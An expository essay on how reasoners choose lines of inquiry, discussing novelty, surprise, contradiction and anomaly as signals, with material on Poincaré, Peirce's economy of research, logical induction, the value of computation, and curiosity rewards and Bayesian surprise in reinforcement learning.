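# Choosing What to Think About: Novelty, Surprise, Contradiction and Anomaly as Guides to Inquiry

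## The problem of choosing what to think about

Scientists, mathematicians and programs that search for proofs can follow only a tiny share of the lines of thought open to them. Choosing which ones to follow is a separate problem from reasoning correctly. Philosophers of science, psychologists and computer scientists have all worked on it, and they keep returning to the same few cues: that something is new, was unexpected, contradicts something else or does not fit a pattern.

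Suppose that a proof is twenty steps long and that ten inference steps are available at each stage. There are then 10^20 possible sequences, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to get through them. Each further step multiplies that time by ten. If a rule that takes little computation eliminates half the options at each stage, about 9.5 × 10^13 sequences remain, and the same machine would finish in a little over a day. But if the rule keeps the step needed for the proof only nine times in ten, and its errors are independent, the chance that it keeps all twenty steps is about 12 per cent. These estimates are crude, since many sequences may prove the same theorem and a sensible search reuses partial results, but the growth in the number of sequences soon outweighs such savings as proofs get longer.

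The French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the classic statement of the problem in his 1908 essay *L'Invention Mathématique*. Anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, but there would be no end of them and most would be of no interest. Creating mathematics consists in making the few useful ones: "Invention is discernment, choice." Poincaré added that this choice can't involve inspecting every combination, because a lifetime would be too short. On his account, useless combinations mostly never reach the inventor's awareness, so the inventor is like an examiner who meets only the candidates who have passed an earlier examination.

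Poincaré thought mathematicians and physicists should choose what to study by the same test. An experimental fact deserves study if it leads to a physical law, and a mathematical fact does if its likeness to other facts leads to a mathematical law. The most fertile combinations often join distant fields, but Poincaré warned against treating this as a recipe, since most such combinations are sterile. His warning applies to any cue for choosing ideas, because a feature that the best ideas share may be just as common among worthless ones.

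An idealised reasoner who already knew every consequence of its own beliefs, which philosophers call logical omniscience, would not have to choose what to think about in mathematics. Everyone else has to ration effort. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce complained that hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood", while checking any one of them takes a great deal of time, energy and money. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) develops an economic account of research choices from this remark. Machines now produce proofs and ideas faster than people can read them, which has put a strain on arXiv, the repository where researchers post papers before peer review. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier (Boboris, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, 2026). In October, arXiv began limiting each author to two papers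 a month, which Gault (2026) attributed to a flood of AI-written work and an overwhelmed team of volunteer moderators. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

### Attention as the rationing of thought

Attention here means how a reasoner divides limited thinking effort among lines of inquiry. A line of inquiry is any question, conjecture, hypothesis or concept that the reasoner could think about further. Psychologists often use "attention" for a quicker process closer to the senses, such as picking one voice out of a noisy room, and engineers use it for a component of neural networks.

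The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention* (2009) describes the many uses the word has had. Some influential theories explain the selectivity of attention by limits on how much sensory information the brain can process, others by limits on how many trains of thought a person can consciously entertain. The second limit is the one relevant to choosing a research problem. John Locke used a separate term, "study", for when a mind fixes on an idea by choice, considers it from all sides and resists the pull of other ideas. That comes close to what a mathematician does with a conjecture, though Locke was describing the state of being absorbed in an idea and did not explain how that idea came to be chosen over others.

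The AI researcher Marvin Minsky (2005), in a draft of *The Emotion Machine*, asked what selects the subjects we think about. His example is a woman called Joan who makes little progress on a report, wanders through the house, and stops to straighten a pile of books. She then has an idea, finds that a key on her keyboard is stuck, and writes the idea down by hand because she might forget it while fixing the key. Each of these turns needs an explanation, including why she tidied the books instead of reading them. Minsky proposed that minds contain many "Critics", processes that each recognise one kind of obstacle and switch the thinker to a method suited to it. For instance, the thinker might use analogy when a problem looks familiar, or substitute a simpler problem when it looks too complex.

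Joan is invented, so her case isn't evidence about brains, but Minsky also retells a real case from the neurologist Antonio Damasio. A patient called Elliot lost parts of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a tumour. He still seemed intelligent, but when asked to sort documents, he was likely to spend the whole day carefully reading one of them or trying to decide whether to sort by name, subject, size or date. Damasio suspected that a loss of emotion had damaged Elliot's ability to make decisions, while Minsky thought that losing Critics might have caused the loss of emotion. On either explanation, a person can reason well about a subject and still be unable to choose which subject to think about.

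### Four signals

A signal is an easily observed feature that a reasoner uses to guess which line of inquiry is worth pursuing. It has to be easy to observe because working out in full what a conjecture would yield may take as much effort as pursuing it, whereas noticing that it clashes with a recent result takes almost none. The guess, made before the work is done, is an estimate of the conjecture's interestingness.

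**Novelty** is how far something is from what the reasoner or its community has already encountered. A shop that opened overnight on a familiar street is novel. Quaternions, a number system in which *a* times *b* need not equal *b* times *a*, were novel when William Rowan Hamilton wrote them down in 1843. A student who first meets them today still finds them new, though mathematicians have long known them, so novelty depends on whose experience it is measured against.

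**Surprise** depends on what the reasoner expected. We are surprised when a friend who is never late turns up two hours late. In mathematics, the chance that two whole numbers picked at random from a very large range share no common factor other than 1 is close to 6/π², or about 61 per cent. Few people who meet the question for the first time expect π, a constant from the geometry of circles, to appear in a problem about divisibility. The everyday word covers two separately defined quantities, surprisal, which measures how improbable an observation was, and Bayesian surprise, which measures how far the observation moves the reasoner's beliefs.

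**Logical conflict** exists when a reasoner accepts two or more statements that cannot all be true. This happens, for example, when someone believes both a colleague who writes that the week's only meeting is on Tuesday and another who writes that it is on Wednesday. In a mathematical example, let *a* and *b* be equal and nonzero. Then *a*² = *ab*. Subtracting *b*² from both sides and factoring gives (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*). Cancelling the common factor gives *a* + *b* = *b*, so 2 = 1. Someone who believes both that common factors always cancel and that 2 differs from 1 must now give up at least one belief or step. The contradiction shows that there is an error somewhere in the assumptions and steps that led to it, but not where. In this case, the error is cancelling *a* − *b*, which is zero.

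An **anomaly** is an observation or result that does not fit an otherwise successful theory or pattern. One example is a household electricity bill that doubles in a month when the family is away. Another comes from the formula *n*² + *n* + 41. It gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39, but at *n* = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41.

### Where the signals come apart

Ordinary speech often blurs novelty, surprise, contradiction and anomaly, and a striking discovery may show all four at once, but simple cases distinguish them. A number made of fifty random digits has almost certainly never been written before, so it is new. Yet nothing about any other number follows from it, and by Poincaré's test it leads to no law. A reasoner who followed novelty alone could produce such numbers forever without learning anything from them.

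An event can be improbable without teaching the observer anything. Suppose someone who is certain that a coin is fair tosses it twenty times. Whatever sequence comes up had a probability of about one in a million, but it does not change the tosser's beliefs about the coin. Suppose a second person thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the coin has two heads, and then sees twenty heads in a row. For this person the run had a probability of roughly one in a thousand, so it was far less improbable than the first person's sequence, yet it raises their belief that the coin has two heads from 0.1 per cent to about 99.9 per cent. A reasoner who investigates events because they are improbable will therefore waste effort on anything random, however well understood.

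An anomaly need not be a strict contradiction. Someone who calculates *n*² + *n* + 41 for *n* = 0 to 39 gets forty primes, but the next value is 1681, which is 41². This breaks the pattern, but it contradicts nothing unless the person has already accepted that every value is prime. Similarly, a reading that looks wrong need not contradict a scientific theory, because a prediction usually also depends on assumptions about instruments and conditions, and any of those may be at fault. Statistical rules allow exceptions: lung cancer in someone who never smoked is compatible with the claim that smoking causes most lung cancer. This difference affects how much effort each signal can justify, because a genuine contradiction guarantees that there is a mistake to find, even if it is a misprint, while an anomaly may be only noise.

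Other combinations also occur. Finding keys in the refrigerator is surprising, though both are familiar. The liar paradox ("This sentence is false") is a contradiction, but no logician finds it new or unexpected. Each signal depends on what a reasoner has encountered, expects or accepts, so the same theorem can produce all four signals in a beginner and none in an expert.

### Truth, promise and hindsight

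Poincaré thought that a sense of beauty filters ideas in the mathematician's mind. He observed that when a sudden inspiration failed on checking, the false idea would almost always have been elegant had it been true. The filter selects ideas for elegance rather than truth, so it can let through a false one even when it is working properly.

Whether an idea is true, whether it is worth working on now, and whether the work turns out to have been worth doing are three separate questions. Lichtenstein (2021) points out in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement* that talk of scientists "choosing" a theory blurs them. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, uses Lichtenstein's reading of Copernicus as an example. In the sixteenth century, the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun was not yet a finished system that anyone could compare with Ptolemy's. Copernicus judged that further repairs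 were unlikely to make the old astronomy both simpler and more accurate, and that a deeper change might do better. He and his contemporaries disagreed mainly about which approach was worth working on.

Scientists often work on ideas they do not believe. *Theory Pursuit* (Whitt 2023) describes nineteenth-century chemists who spent years developing John Dalton's atomic theory without accepting it. Duerr and Fischer add that researchers study some models that everyone knows to be false, such as Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods segregate, because they are instructive. It is also easy to find truths that are not worth pursuing, such as the sum of two random fifty-digit numbers.

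The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought it backwards to demand a guarantee of success before anyone pursues an idea, since only the research itself could supply one. According to Fischer, researchers don't have to choose between a guarantee and mere hope, because reasons can fall short of a guarantee and still be reasons. Signals such as surprise and contradiction are reasons of this kind, if they work. The same signal can count against accepting a theory but in favor of pursuing it. A contradiction inside a theory is a strong reason not to accept it, yet *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) defends working on theories with serious conceptual or empirical faults, provided that they have the resources to solve problems that would otherwise stay unsolved.

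For Duerr and Fischer, an idea's pursuit-worthiness depends on the balance of what it might yield, how likely it is to yield it, and the resources the work would take. Suppose two conjectures would each need a month of work. The first has a 90 per cent chance of success and would yield 1 unit of value, while the second has a 5 per cent chance and would yield 40. The second has the higher expected value, 2 against 0.9, although it will probably fail. Duerr and Fischer doubt that scientists can usually put numbers on such things, and expect competent judges to rank the prospects instead. Comparison matters in any case, because a fruitful idea may still be the wrong one to work on if a better one is available. Occasionally the uncertainty hardly matters, as when physicists expected the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider to teach them a great deal whether it found the particle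 or excluded it.

A project's outcome depends partly on luck, so a single success or failure is weak evidence about the judgement behind it. Fischer still sees a use for judging projects in hindsight, because an approach with a good record deserves some confidence on the next problem. Fischer also notes the danger of anachronism, where a later reader judges earlier researchers by standards that did not exist when they had to choose.

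### What different kinds of evidence could settle

Mathematical theory can establish what a signal measures and under what conditions following it must help or must fail, but not how often actual research meets those conditions. Experiments on programs come closer to a causal answer, because a researcher can run one solver twice on the same problems with the same budget, with and without the signal, and measure the effort saved. But these tests need problems with a known answer or an automatic score, and open research has few of them.

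Experiments with people can show whether an unexpected or conflicting fact changes what someone remembers, doubts or tests next. Few participants can spend years pursuing the consequences, so these studies provide more evidence about how such facts guide thought than about whether following them was wise.

Case histories cover many years, so they can trace how one anomaly or contradiction led to a discovery and what the people involved believed along the way. They cannot show how often such leads succeed, because historians mostly write about the anomalies that mattered. Ten successes from twenty anomalies would be a far better record than ten from ten thousand. Researchers can calculate success rates from large records of papers, citations and referees' scores, but what a community cites or praises reflects fashion as well as worth. These records can test whether a signal is a useful guide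 only if researchers can measure the signal from information available before the outcome. For example, if people called a finding surprising after it had made its author famous, that is no evidence that surprise would have picked it out beforehand.

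## Theory: why pure mathematics poses the problem too

Experimental scientists can be unsure where to look next because they haven't observed everything. Mathematicians, however, don't need new observations to find a theorem of arithmetic, since every such theorem already follows from axioms they accept. Taken literally, the standard theory of rational belief implies that a perfect reasoner would find nothing in mathematics surprising and would have no reason to prove anything.

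In Bayesian probability, a reasoner gives each statement a degree of belief between 0 and 1 and revises it as evidence arrives. One rule is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this rule to the 87,653rd digit of π. If the digit is a 7, then "the digit is a 7" is a mathematical truth, and "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

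The same holds for deep theorems. Fermat stated his last theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number above 2, in about 1637, and mathematicians had no proof until Andrew Wiles completed one in 1994. An ideal Bayesian who accepted the axioms would have given the theorem probability 1 throughout. The proof would then have had zero surprisal, because −log 1 = 0, and zero Bayesian surprise, because it would have changed none of the reasoner's beliefs.

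### Logical omniscience

The ideal Bayesian is logically omniscient. This idealisation is harmless in many problems about the physical world, where the main uncertainty is about facts. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference between factual and logical uncertainty with a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure what it will output because the input depends on a coin toss that we didn't see, and no amount of thought will reveal how the coin landed. Or we might be unsure because the program computes a distant digit of π that we haven't worked out, although we could settle it by thought alone.

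Real reasoners lack logical omniscience partly because they run out of time, but faster computers would not solve the problem. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it follows from the usual axioms. So no program can calculate, for every statement, how long to search for a proof before concluding that none exists.

A well-known defence of Bayesian probability is that anyone who breaks its rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This standard is too demanding in mathematics, because a bookmaker can set up such a loss just by knowing a theorem that the bettor doesn't. Ian Hacking, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, online edition 2012), objected that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost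 more than the prize. Some philosophers still defend logical omniscience as a standard for ideal rationality. They may be right, but a logically omniscient reasoner has no thinking left to do, and so is not a useful model for someone deciding what to think about.

### Belief that changes through thinking alone

The British statistician I. J. Good recognised the difficulty in 1950. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a degree of belief that changes as the reasoner thinks, without any new observation. In chess, for example, the rules and the position determine which moves win, yet a player's estimate of a move can change with further analysis.

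A reasoner wants to know whether 8,633 is prime. About one number in nine of that size is, so a reasonable starting estimate is 11 per cent. The number is odd, which doubles the estimate to 22 per cent. It is not divisible by 3 or 5, which raises the estimate to about 41 per cent, and ruling out 7 and 11 raises it to about 53 per cent. Each further prime ruled out, up to 83, raises the estimate again, until it is close to certainty. The next prime is 89, and 89 × 97 = 8,633, so the estimate drops to zero. The reasoner's estimate changed at every step without any new observation of the world.

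Hacking proposed relaxing the rules of probability to permit this. A person would have to be certain of a logical truth only once they knew it was one, and to respect an implication only once they knew it held. A student could then be 90 per cent sure of one statement and 50 per cent sure of another that it implies, until they noticed the connection. The relaxed rules allow mathematical uncertainty, but they don't determine how confident the student should be before noticing. Someone could be 99 per cent sure, for no reason, that a remote digit of π is a 9 without breaking any of these rules.

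### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues tried to fill that gap with a method called logical induction. They imagine a stock market in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's degree of belief, so a price of 40 cents means 40 per cent confidence. A slow theorem-proving program adds to the list of established results day by day.

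Traders look for mistakes in the prices. Suppose that a share in a conjecture costs 40 cents and a share in its negation costs 45. A trader who buys both pays 85 cents and is sure to collect $1, without knowing anything about the conjecture. Another trader might notice that a price keeps swinging between 30 and 60 cents, and profit by repeatedly buying low and selling high. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Traders can use only strategies that a program can compute fairly quickly (in polynomial time), since otherwise a trader could win by knowing every theorem.

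Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this standard. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one large fund, then searches for prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing. They also showed that several reasonable habits of belief follow from this standard. If there is no quick way to predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents for large *n*. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, the prices of later theorems in the series settle near a dollar, often long before the theorem prover reaches them.

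This restores surprise to mathematics, because a theorem was unexpected in a precise sense if it traded at 10 cents the day before it was proved. But a price doesn't indicate whether a statement is worth examining. The claim that the 10^100th digit of π is even would trade near 50 cents, about as uncertain as a statement can be, and settling it would probably teach mathematicians nothing else.

Garrabrant and colleagues say that their logical induction algorithm does not choose what to think about. Someone curious about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has no obvious way to make the algorithm focus on it. They suggest that a separate program could consult a logical inductor about which other facts are likely to bear on the conjecture, but they call this speculation. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and no program can calculate in general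 how long the algorithm will take to become confident of a theorem.

### Expected benefit minus cost

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a Bayesian's decisions worse on average, and makes them better whenever it might change what the person does. We have to choose what to think about only because thinking takes time and effort. If it took neither, the best policy would be to think about everything.

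Charles Sanders Peirce worked on this problem in an 1879 note on the economy of research. Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) describes the note as a model of how much effort to give each of several investigations, based on how exact each result is and what that exactness costs. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, argues that the note may have been the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

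In *§23. Economy of Research* (online edition 2004), Peirce valued knowledge that leads to other knowledge by the trouble it saves in reaching that other knowledge. As an investigation becomes more exact, each further gain in exactness is worth less and takes more resources, so at some point the investigation stops being worth continuing. Peirce advised beginning with the most rewarding study, continuing until starting another would be equally rewarding, and then dividing effort between them. For example, suppose that successive days on one problem would yield 10, 6 and 3 units of value, and successive days on another 7 and 4. Someone with three days should spend two on the first problem and one on the second.

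Peirce also noticed that studies affect each other's value. Obtaining one result makes another less worth having if both would do the same job, while two results that are useful only together are not worth much separately. Mathematicians often face the second case, when a proof needs two lemmas (intermediate results) and neither saves any work by itself. This reasoning applies without a laboratory. *Reflections on Peirce's Concepts of Testability and The Economy of Research* (2022) quotes Peirce's list of what testing a hypothesis uses up as "money, time, energy, thought".

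The modern version came from decision theory and computer science. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces it to Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information, which James Matheson applied to computations in 1968. Good independently proposed the same idea that year as a way to control a chess program's search. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it into a general theory in work including *Principles of metareasoning* (1991).

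Their central quantity is the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it as the expected improvement in the reasoner's decision from doing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all that computing. If the reasoner will stop after one step, this simplifies to:

value of a computation = expected value of the best option afterwards − value of the best option now − cost of the computation

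Further thinking has no benefit unless its result might change what the reasoner does. A chess program that is already certain of its best move gains nothing by analysing it further. Similarly, a mathematician gains little by checking a lemma if they would pursue the same proof whatever the answer. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) applies this approach to testing whether a number is prime. Learning that a new algorithm is reliable is worth more if the best available algorithm is poor, and little if the reasoner thought the new one unlikely to work.

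A reasoner who looks only one step ahead can give up too soon, because it can take several results to change a decision. Hay and colleagues proved that the best long-term policy continues whenever one more step is worth taking on its own, and that it sometimes continues even when one more step isn't. They also proved a limit on how many steps the best policy takes on average. If knowing everything relevant would save 100 hours and each step takes 5 hours, that limit is 20 steps. A particular investigation may still be worth continuing past 20 steps, because the decision depends on what further steps could gain, not on the time already spent.

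Another of their results bears on novelty, surprise and similar signals. It shows that no score that depends only on the line of inquiry itself can always produce the right ranking. Suppose a reasoner must choose one of three options. "Gamble" is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, "Steady" is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and "Fallback" has a known value. Before choosing, the reasoner can find out the exact value of Gamble, Steady or both, but each investigation subtracts 0.2 from the result. If Fallback is worth 0, it is better to investigate Gamble first, for an expected result of 1.05 against 1.01. If Fallback is worth 1, it is better to investigate Steady first, for 1.20 against 1.14. The better order changes with the value of Fallback, even though Gamble and Steady are the same in both cases.

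### A worked example

Suppose that a mathematician measures benefit in hours of later work saved, as Peirce suggested, and has three lemmas to choose from.

| Lemma | Chance that it helps | Hours saved if it does | Hours it costs | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100 | 5 | +5 |
| B | 60% | 10 | 4 | +2 |
| Random | 0.1% | 100 | 5 | −4.9 |

Lemma A is the best choice, although B is more likely to help. It makes sense to try both if there are nine hours, but four hours is only enough for B. The choice also depends on guesses that are hard to make accurately. For example, if A's true chance of helping is 5 per cent, its expected gain is zero.

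The random lemma has a 0.1 per cent chance of helping and would need a 5 per cent chance to break even. By Bayes' theorem, a signal can raise the chance that far only if it is about 53 times as common among useful lemmas as among useless ones. A signal that is only ten times as common raises the chance to about 1 per cent, and following it loses four hours on average. So a signal can be informative and still not be worth following on its own. Signals are more useful when the mathematician has already narrowed the field. One that is only twice as common among useful lemmas would raise A's chance from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent, and its expected gain from 5 hours to about 13.

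### Why signals have to be cheap

The figures in the table are made up, and calculating them properly might take as long as proving the lemmas. The mathematician could first ask whether that calculation is worth doing, but answering that also takes effort, and so does deciding whether to ask. At some point the mathematician has to act on an estimate without calculating whether it was worth making.

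Suppose one of 1,000 random lemmas would save a mathematician 100 hours, and each takes five hours to try. Trying them all would take 5,000 hours. Spending an hour estimating the value of each would take 1,000 hours, far more than the useful lemma saves, even if the estimates were perfect. Glancing at each for ten seconds would take less than three hours. If the mathematician picks out the useful lemma and 15 useless ones this way, trying all 16 takes 80 hours, for a net saving of about 17 hours. With 30 useless ones instead of 15, there is a net loss of about 58 hours. A rough signal can therefore succeed where an exact calculation would fail, but only if it raises few enough false alarms.

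Rough estimates have some experimental support. Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, studied programs that choose which measurements to make before a decision. Such a program may estimate the value of information many times in a single run, which takes a lot of computing time. Tolpin and Shimony found that cruder estimates greatly reduced the computation with little loss in the quality of the final decisions. However, their test problem had clearly defined measurements and rewards, and a mathematician choosing a research topic rarely has either.

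A reasoner can also judge a signal once and reuse that judgment many times. Working out whether unexpected results tend to be fruitful might take months, but the answer can then be applied quickly to every new result. The regress remains, since somebody had to decide that the study was worth doing, but a reasoner need not repeat the calculation for each lemma, provided that new problems resemble the old ones.

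### The debate over pursuit-worthiness

Philosophers of science disagree about what to use when nobody has the numbers. Duerr and Fischer keep Peirce's comparison of benefits and costs but describe both in terms of the qualities scientists look for in a theory, such as fitting the evidence, explaining a lot and cohering with other knowledge. They call this the virtue-economic account. Many philosophers doubt that simplicity, for example, is a reason to believe a theory, but Duerr and Fischer think it is much less controversial as a reason to work on one.

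Duerr and Fischer's evaluators need scientific knowledge, good judgement and consistency. Someone who ranks one idea above another because it explains more must weigh explanation consistently with their verdicts on other cases, usually well-known ones. The most serious difficulty is that well-known cases are mostly successes. If judges adjust their standards until they favor ideas that everyone now knows were right, the standards may fit history well and still predict poorly. Duerr and Fischer could answer that judges should include ideas that looked equally promising and failed, though historians have written much less about those. Their account also needs some adapting for pure mathematics, where a conjecture usually has no experimental evidence to fit.

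Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, asks what kind of reason a theory's promise gives us to pursue it. Around 1980, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and a landmark 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren nevertheless pursued the theory that bacteria caused many ulcers, and eventually won a Nobel Prize for it. Fleisher thinks they were rational by the standards of good inquiry even while most of the evidence was against them. One reason he gives for pursuing a theory is that researchers can test it. Most testable theories are false, so testability is weak evidence of truth, but researchers learn something from a test whatever the result.

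Fleisher calls such considerations inquisitive reasons and argues that they belong with evidence among the reasons proper to seeking knowledge, rather than with merely practical reasons such as convenience. The natural objection is that pursuing a theory is an action, so any reason for doing it must be practical, even if the goal is knowledge. Fleisher replies that inquisitive reasons share important features with evidence, including a distinction between the right and wrong kinds of reason. A bribe might give someone a reason to study a theory, but it would be the wrong kind of reason for thinking that the theory deserves study. The dispute does not change the ranking of lemmas A and B, but it does affect whether a mathematician who ignores a promising contradiction has inquired badly or only managed their time badly.

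In 2022 the philosopher Jamie Shaw doubted that there are any general criteria for which ideas are worth pursuing. The comparison of Gamble and Steady gives this doubt some mathematical support, because which of the two was better to investigate depended on an unrelated third option. In real research, the right choice also depends on who is available, what they know and what equipment they have, so an idea worth pursuing in one laboratory may not be worth pursuing in another.

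The best reply is that a standard can be general even if the things that meet it share no easily observed feature. Health economists compare the benefits and costs of very different treatments without supposing that the best ones have anything else in common, and Duerr and Fischer compare research in the same way. Expected benefit minus cost gives a definite answer in both versions of the Gamble and Steady problem, although the answers differ. Shaw's doubt is much harder to dismiss when applied to signals. Surprise might be a good guide for someone choosing lemmas about prime numbers and a poor one for someone choosing drugs to test, and we cannot use the theory of rational choice to determine in advance which fields surprise works in.

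## Theory: measures of novelty, surprise and progress

Testing whether surprise is a good guide in a particular field requires a way to measure it. Many of the formulas for measuring surprise and novelty come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. Rewards from outside the program are often rare. For example, a program in a maze may wander for a long time before it first finds the exit. Since about 1990, researchers have tried giving such programs an extra reward for encountering something new or unexpected, so they have had to define novelty and surprise precisely enough for a machine to calculate them.

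Each of the main definitions below, after the first, repairs a fault in the one before, although researchers did not always invent them in this order. Two coins are enough to show most of these faults. One is a fair coin, and the person tossing it knows that it is fair. The other is a mystery coin, and the person tossing it considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(1,1).

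### Visit counts

The simplest way to measure novelty is to count. If a program has been in situation *s* a total of *N*(*s*) times, a common choice of reward is:

reward = 1 / √*N*(*s*)

The first visit earns a reward of 1, the fourth 1/2 and the hundredth 1/10. Novelty search, a related method, rewards a program for behaving unlike earlier ones.

Count-based measures of novelty don't account for what the reasoner already knows. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias are equally new before their first toss, though only the second has a bias left to discover. Even a coin we have inspected and found to have two heads would earn the full novelty reward on its first toss.

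A count also depends on how we sort observations into categories. If every toss belongs to the category "a toss of this coin", the coin is no longer new after a hundred tosses. But if we record runs of twenty tosses, there are 1,048,576 possible runs, and a thousand of them would more likely than not all be different, so the same coin would seem new for a very long time. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Position*, point out that when there are more possible objects than anyone could meet, a count depends entirely on how we group similar ones, and so on a model of the world. The problem is extreme in mathematics, where every theorem is new if we go by its exact statement, but hardly any is new if the category is "a fact about whole numbers".

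### Surprisal and prediction error

Surprisal replaces the count with a prediction:

surprisal = −log₂ *P*(observation)

A head from the two-headed coin has probability 1, so its surprisal is zero even on the first toss. A head from the fair coin has probability 1/2, so its surprisal is 1 bit. A head on the mystery coin's first toss also has a surprisal of 1 bit, because someone who considers every bias equally likely should give heads a probability of 1/2.

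Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded programs for the surprisal of what they saw next, given what they had just seen and done. They measured this as the squared difference between the predicted and actual observation, which is equivalent to surprisal if errors follow a bell curve of fixed width. They trained the programs in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, with no other reward, including the game score. One version scored higher than a randomly acting program in 75 per cent of the Atari games and lower in a few. Burda and colleagues suggested that surprisal works as a reward because game designers lead players from one new thing to the next.

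Maximising surprisal is a problem because random processes never stop producing it. A fair coin yields 1 bit on every toss, even the millionth, so a program that maximises surprisal will look for whatever is most random.

### The noisy-TV problem

Suppose a program exploring a maze is rewarded whenever it fails to predict what it sees next. If it comes across a television showing random static, it can't predict the next frame, so every frame earns a reward and it has no reason to leave. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this problem to the earliest work on prediction error as a reward, at the start of the 1990s.

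In 2018, Burda and colleagues tested a curiosity reward in a maze with nine rooms. The program started in the room furthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing, and it received 1 point for reaching the goal. Programs rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while programs that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and gave the program an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some programs still learned to reach the goal consistently if they ran for long enough.

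The remote control mattered because one of the two versions tested described each scene by the features that helped it work out which action it had just taken. Such a program might ignore static that it can't affect, but the remote control let it change the channel, which made the random pictures a result of its own actions.

Burda and colleagues did not see this problem in the ordinary games, so it is not a reason to expect prediction error to fail everywhere. But they also noted that the source need not be truly random, since a poor learning method, a model that is too simple, or missing information can make something just as unpredictable. The digits of π are an example in pure mathematics. Someone who doesn't recognise them has about one chance in ten of guessing the next digit, and so receives about 3.3 bits of surprisal per digit for as long as they keep reading.

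### Bayesian surprise

In *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, Baldi (2002) began from a similar paradox. Television "snow" is the most boring programme there is, yet by Shannon's standard measure of information, which is the same as surprisal, it carries the most. Baldi's solution was to measure how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs, instead of how improbable it was. The version now in common use comes from Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*:

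Bayesian surprise = ∫ *P*(*M*|*D*) log [*P*(*M*|*D*) / *P*(*M*)] d*M*

Here *M* is a hypothesis and *D* is the observation. For each hypothesis, we take the logarithm of the ratio of its new (posterior) probability to its old (prior) one, then average these logarithms, weighting each by the new probability. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior.

For the fair coin there is only one hypothesis, and no toss can change its probability, so the Bayesian surprise is zero. For the mystery coin, let *p* be the chance of heads. Every value of *p* starts with a density of 1, and after one head the density becomes 2*p*, which statisticians call Beta(2,1). A bias of 0.9 is now 1.8 times as plausible as before, while a bias of 0.1 is only 0.2 times as plausible. The average is:

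∫₀¹ 2*p* ln(2*p*) d*p* = ln 2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.193

This value is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, and equals about 0.28 bits. So a head has the same surprisal from either coin, but only a head from the mystery coin changes what we believe.

The effect shrinks as the bias becomes known. Suppose heads and tails have come up equally often, so the forecast for the next toss is still 50 per cent.

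| Tosses of the mystery coin so far | Surprisal of a head on the next toss | Bayesian surprise of that head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| 1 head, 1 tail | 1 bit | 0.16 bits |
| 4 heads, 4 tails | 1 bit | 0.069 bits |
| 10 heads, 10 tails | 1 bit | 0.032 bits |
| 50 heads, 50 tails | 1 bit | 0.0070 bits |
| 500 heads, 500 tails | 1 bit | 0.0007 bits |

Baldi proved that in simple cases like this the surprise of each new observation falls roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of observations so far. (Baldi's 2002 formula measured the divergence in the opposite direction, which gives 0.307 nats for the first head, but both versions are zero when beliefs don't change.)

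This explains why the television should become boring. Snow is surprising when it first appears on the screen because it might mean a storm, a curious toddler or, in Baldi's example, a military putsch. After a few seconds the viewer expects snow, and further frames don't change what the viewer believes.

Bayesian surprise is also zero for rare events that have no bearing on the question. Suppose the mystery coin has a 1 in 6,000 chance of landing on its edge, whatever its bias. Landing on its edge would have a surprisal of about 12.6 bits, but it wouldn't change our beliefs about the bias. Itti and Baldi use this kind of case to argue against methods that simply look for outliers, since an observation that is equally improbable under every hypothesis can't help us choose between them.

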